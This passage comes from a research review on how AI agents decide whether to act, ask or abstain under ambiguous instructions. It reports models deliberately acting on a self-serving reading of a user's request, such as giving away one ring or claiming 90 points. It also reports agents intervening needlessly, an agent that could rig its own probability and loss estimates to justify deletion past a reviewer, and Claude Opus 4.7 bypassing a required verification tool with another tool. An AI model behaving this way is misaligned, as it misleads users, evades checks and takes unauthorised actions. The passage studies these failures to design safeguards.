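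This seems to contradict AgentAbstain, where agents usually erred by carrying on. The format of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues' prompt listed asking and changing the constraints as options alongside acting, whereas agents in AgentAbstain had to notice a problem while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested on both, completed 90.5% of the clear tasks in AgentAbstain, so it can rarely have stopped without reason there. Yet in Li and colleagues' tasks, it often intervened needlessly when the goal was uncertain.

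The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues added an exact description of what each type of response had to contain. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. The measured rate at which an agent asks needless questions may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

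The shared-action rule is a worst-case rule that uses no probabilities and assigns a loss of 0 to an acceptable action and 1 to any other. If "acceptable" means a loss of 0 in the inbox example, no action is acceptable under all three readings, so the agent always asks, as it does under the minimax rule. If "acceptable" means a loss of at most 6, archiving is acceptable under all three readings, with losses of 5, 0 and 6, so the agent can archive without asking. However, it will archive even when there is a 97% chance that the user wanted the mail deleted, whereas MBR would delete it.

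### Learning from copied environments

Li and colleagues could compute which actions were acceptable because their tasks were small and fully specified. For most agent tasks, a developer has to try an action to find out what it leads to. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried actions in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools and a simulated user, to train a controller called SURE-Act.

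They paused an agent at a point where it had to decide what to do next and made several copies of the environment. In each copy, they forced the agent to take a different type of action for one turn:

- ask the user a question
- search for information
- make a change that it can undo
- make a change that it can't undo

The agent then finished the task in its usual way. The researchers recorded whether it succeeded, how much the interaction cost and whether it made a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorization. They repeated this at 1,036 decision points, which gave 3,115 outcomes.

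A small language model learned to predict the three results from the last twelve turns of the conversation and the proposed type of action. SURE-Act combines the predictions into a utility,

Q(a) = S(a) − λC(a) − ηR(a)

where S is the predicted score for success, C the interaction cost and R the score for a critical error. At each decision, it picks the allowed type of action with the highest utility, and the original agent writes the actual question or command.

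Both weights, λ and η, were 1, so a critical error counted no more than failing the task. With these weights, an action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points and the chance of a critical error by 9 is an improvement, if the interaction penalty is the same. SURE-Act could use weights as lopsided as the inbox losses, but its default weights protect a user's data much less.

When the controller made every decision, the agent's performance got worse. Each trial had measured the effect of one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, not of a series of forced actions. Liu, Jiao and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule: when the controller proposes the same type of action three times in a row, it hands the rest of the task back to the agent. The table shows the results with this rule. ToolSandbox scores run from 0 to 1, and a critical error reduces a task's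 score to 0.

| Agent and tasks | Change in score | Test splits with a gain | Change in critical-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar types of task | +0.034 | 20 of 22 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B, new types of task | +0.022 | 18 of 21 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B, new types of task | +0.058 | 20 of 22 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-14B, new types of task | +0.025 | 17 of 20 | not reported |

The gains are uncertain. The test splits reuse the same types of task, and when Liu, Jiao and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% intervals for the two smaller agents' gains included zero. SURE-Act also scored 0.151 higher than rules adapted from SAGE-Agent and 0.144 higher than rules adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act, with intervals that excluded zero. But both sets of rules intervened at every decision, mostly to ask questions, and did worse than the unmodified agent.

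It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, but always with the same type of action, raised the score by 0.008, compared with 0.028 for SURE-Act in the same experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, and a repeat gave the same result. The stopping rule may account for much of the benefit.

For ambiguous instructions, the most discouraging result comes from 24 matched pairs of situations. In each pair, the agent lacked the same fact, but in one version it could look the fact up and in the other only the user knew it. The controller ranked searching above asking every time, so it got none of the pairs right. Across ordinary decisions it chose to ask only 0.36% of the time, so a controller like this would hardly ever ask which branches a user meant.

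### What one trial per action leaves out

Each of the 3,115 outcomes came from a single trial. When the researchers repeated the trials with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even with the models at their least random setting. Rare harm is a bigger problem because it usually won't occur in a single trial.

Even a very large number of decision points might not solve this, because of how the controller learns to rank actions. Part of its training compares two actions at the same point and penalizes the controller unless it scores the action that turned out better above the other by at least the observed margin. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove that this penalty favours the action that turns out better more often, which may not be the one with the better average outcome.

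Their numerical example has a direct counterpart for deletion. Suppose that deleting turns out 0.1 better than asking in 89% of cases and 0.9 worse in the other 11%. On average it is worse, because

0.89 × 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.9 = −0.01

A controller trained only with the ranking penalty would still prefer to delete, even if the harm were ten times as large. Like the MAP rule, the penalty responds to how often deletion goes wrong, not to how bad the mistake is. SURE-Act's training also fits the three outcomes directly, which works against this effect. Liu, Jiao and colleagues describe an alternative that learns the average difference between two actions, but they have not tested it.

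The trial scores must also be meaningful. In a second environment, the researchers cut each trial short to save computation. The benchmark scored unfinished conversations as zero, so only handing the task to a human could score above zero, and the controller chose that at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers rejected the result because the shortened trials had caused it. A scoring error like this is easy to spot when the controller always makes the same choice, but one that affected only some actions could go unnoticed.

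Copying also works only for what a developer can simulate. A copy of a mailbox can show which messages a command would delete, but not how much the user would miss them.

### A loss table in which silence is expensive

Jiang and colleagues set their losses by hand. In their experiments, a model could answer a question directly, gather more context first, pass the question to a larger model or abstain. The loss was

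(1 if wrong, 0 if right) + h + 0.05k

where h is 0 if the evidence supports the answer, 0.5 if nobody can verify it and 1 if the evidence contradicts it. The operating cost k is 1 for a direct answer, 2 for gathering context, 2.3 for the larger model and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining counts as a wrong answer with no other penalty, so its loss is 1.0.

| Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|
| Right direct answer, supported by evidence | 0.05 |
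| Right answer from the larger model, supported by evidence | 0.115 |
| Abstain | 1.00 |
| Wrong direct answer, unverifiable | 1.55 |
| Wrong direct answer, contradicted by evidence | 2.05 |

If right answers are supported and wrong ones contradicted, answering directly has a lower expected loss than abstaining when the answer is more than 52.5% likely to be right. If wrong answers are unverifiable instead, the threshold falls to about 37%. These thresholds may suit a quiz, where a blank scores no better than a mistake. The inbox agent's threshold for deleting was higher, at 96%, because asking had only 1/25 of the loss of a wrong deletion, while abstaining here has about half the loss of the worst direct answer.

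Jiang and colleagues used this loss to compare three kinds of controller: one that always takes the same action, one that picks an action for each group of questions, and one that decides case by case. None was best on every dataset. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, the case-by-case controller had an average loss of 0.897, compared with 1.000 for always abstaining. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the grouping controller had the lowest average loss, at 0.720. The case-by-case controller's loss was 0.755, slightly worse than the 0.752 for always answering directly.

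Jiang and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,900 examples to tell reliably whether a case-by-case controller was helping, but FOLIO had only 203. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the useful signal, so half the signal requires four times as many examples. A company with a few hundred labelled requests might do better to set one policy for deletions and another for searches than to train a model to judge each request.

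They then varied the weights one at a time, changing those for errors and unsupported answers by 25% and the one for operating cost by a factor of two. The best type of controller was the same under all seven weightings on FOLIO and on A-OKVQA, another set of questions about images. On HallusionBench it changed under two of the seven, once when errors counted for more and once when unsupported answers counted for less, and the margins were small.

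This is reassuring only for small mistakes in the loss. The experiment changed the loss from abstaining only along with the weight on errors, so it does not show what would happen if abstaining carried a low loss. An agent's losses are also uncertain by much more than 25%. In the inbox example, the agent had no need to ask questions when the loss for a wrong deletion was 20, but it needed near certainty to delete when the loss was 1,000.

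### How close these systems come to MBR

None of these systems lists the things a user may have meant by an instruction and gives each one a probability.

| Work | Possible meanings | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAbstain | Not listed | None | Right or wrong |
| Li and colleagues | All admissible preferences or goals | None | Acceptable or not |
| SURE-Act | Not listed | Predicted scores for success and critical error | Weighted sum of three outcomes |
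| Jiang and colleagues | Not listed | No probabilities of meanings | Hand-set formula |
| Papamarkou and colleagues | Unknown facts about the task | Updated as evidence arrives | Utilities that may be uncertain |

SURE-Act is more similar to MBR than it appears in the table. MBR calculates an action's expected loss by adding up the contribution from each reading of the instruction, while SURE-Act estimates the total directly from experience with similar situations. If its estimates were perfect, it would choose the same action as MBR without listing the readings. But nobody can inspect the intermediate steps. If SURE-Act recommends deleting a branch, a reviewer can't tell whether the estimate accounted for the possibility that the user meant only local branches.

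In Li and colleagues' work, the scoring program goes through the possible preferences. The models receive the task and may choose a response without going through those preferences themselves.

Papamarkou and colleagues' proposal is the closest in form. A separate controller keeps probabilities for the unknown facts that matter to a task and treats the language model as one source of evidence among several. When agents are writing code, for example, the unknown fact may be whether the current version will pass its tests. The controller updates that probability after each message from a code writer or a safety checker, and calls another tool only if the expected improvement justifies the call. The unknown fact could also be what the user meant. The position paper illustrates the proposal with worked examples but does not test it experimentally. Papamarkou and colleagues also warn that repeated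 tool calls can produce related evidence, which a controller could wrongly count as independent confirmation.

### Picking the convenient reading

A model may also identify the likely reading and deliberately act on a different one because it suits a goal in its prompt. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models on conflicts between such a goal and the user's request. In one prompt, the model had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them.

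Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. They did so even when they had 10,000 objects, and the value of the object made no difference. Yet both models had interpreted the request correctly, since they always gave the right answer to a separate multiple-choice question about whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

Another test used a card game with a rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings. Choi and colleagues swapped the rewards in half the cases, so a model that always used the same reading would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more profitable reading more often than the other two proprietary models. In one case it calculated that its card earned 10 points, looked for another interpretation that would give 90, and wrote, "I would argue for interpretation #2 and claim 90 points."

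Not every model behaved this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the Qwen models gave away more than one ring, and models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's long reasoning did not generally exploit the loopholes. The written reasoning may not be what produced the choice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The conflict in the prompts was deliberate, but real prompts can contain similar conflicts, for example if a company tells its support agent to keep refunds low and a customer asks for "some money back".

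### Why the agent should not supply its own numbers

MBR would not prevent this behaviour if the agent provided the readings, probabilities and losses itself. Suppose a company tells the inbox agent to save storage space, which favours deletion. With honest probabilities of 0.70 for deleting, 0.25 for archiving and 0.05 for unsubscribing, the agent should archive. It can justify deletion in several ways:

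- It can raise the probability of deletion to 0.97, which brings the expected loss of deleting down to 3.
- It can keep the probabilities and reduce the loss from a wrong deletion from 100 to 10, which also gives 3.
- It can leave the other two readings off the list, which gives 0.

Each time, the arithmetic is correct and deletion has the lowest expected loss, so a reviewer who checked only the calculation would find nothing wrong. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a prompt that favours deletion could bias its estimates the same way.

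The ring experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because the models' answers about what the user wanted were correct and their error was in what they did next. If a program had taken those answers and applied a loss chosen by the user, it would have handed over more than one ring. Choi and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the models' answers might change if the models could detect that those answers would determine the action.

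Separating the judge from the actor reduces the exposure. A separate model can estimate the probabilities without seeing the actor's assigned goal, while the user or the developer sets the losses. The judge should see the original instruction and the actual commands, because if it sees only the actor's summary, the actor still controls the evidence. Running the judge before every irreversible action could also catch some of the AgentAbstain failures where a tool's output already contained the warning sign. Liu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if a specification, a verification or the authority to act is missing.

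A separate judge can still be wrong. If both models interpret "clean up" as "delete", the judge will approve the deletion with high confidence. If it estimates harm with a learned score, it inherits that score's errors, as MBR did with translation metrics. The losses may also favour whoever set them. A company that wants to save storage could set a low loss for deleted mail, and an independent judge would still apply it.

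A harmful plan is more likely to be approved if the actor can retry after the judge rejects it. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, an actor that submits ten versions of a harmful plan will get at least one approved about 40% of the time. The system should limit retries or send the request to the user after a rejection. It must also block other routes to the same result. In one AgentAbstain task, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification tool by using a different tool.
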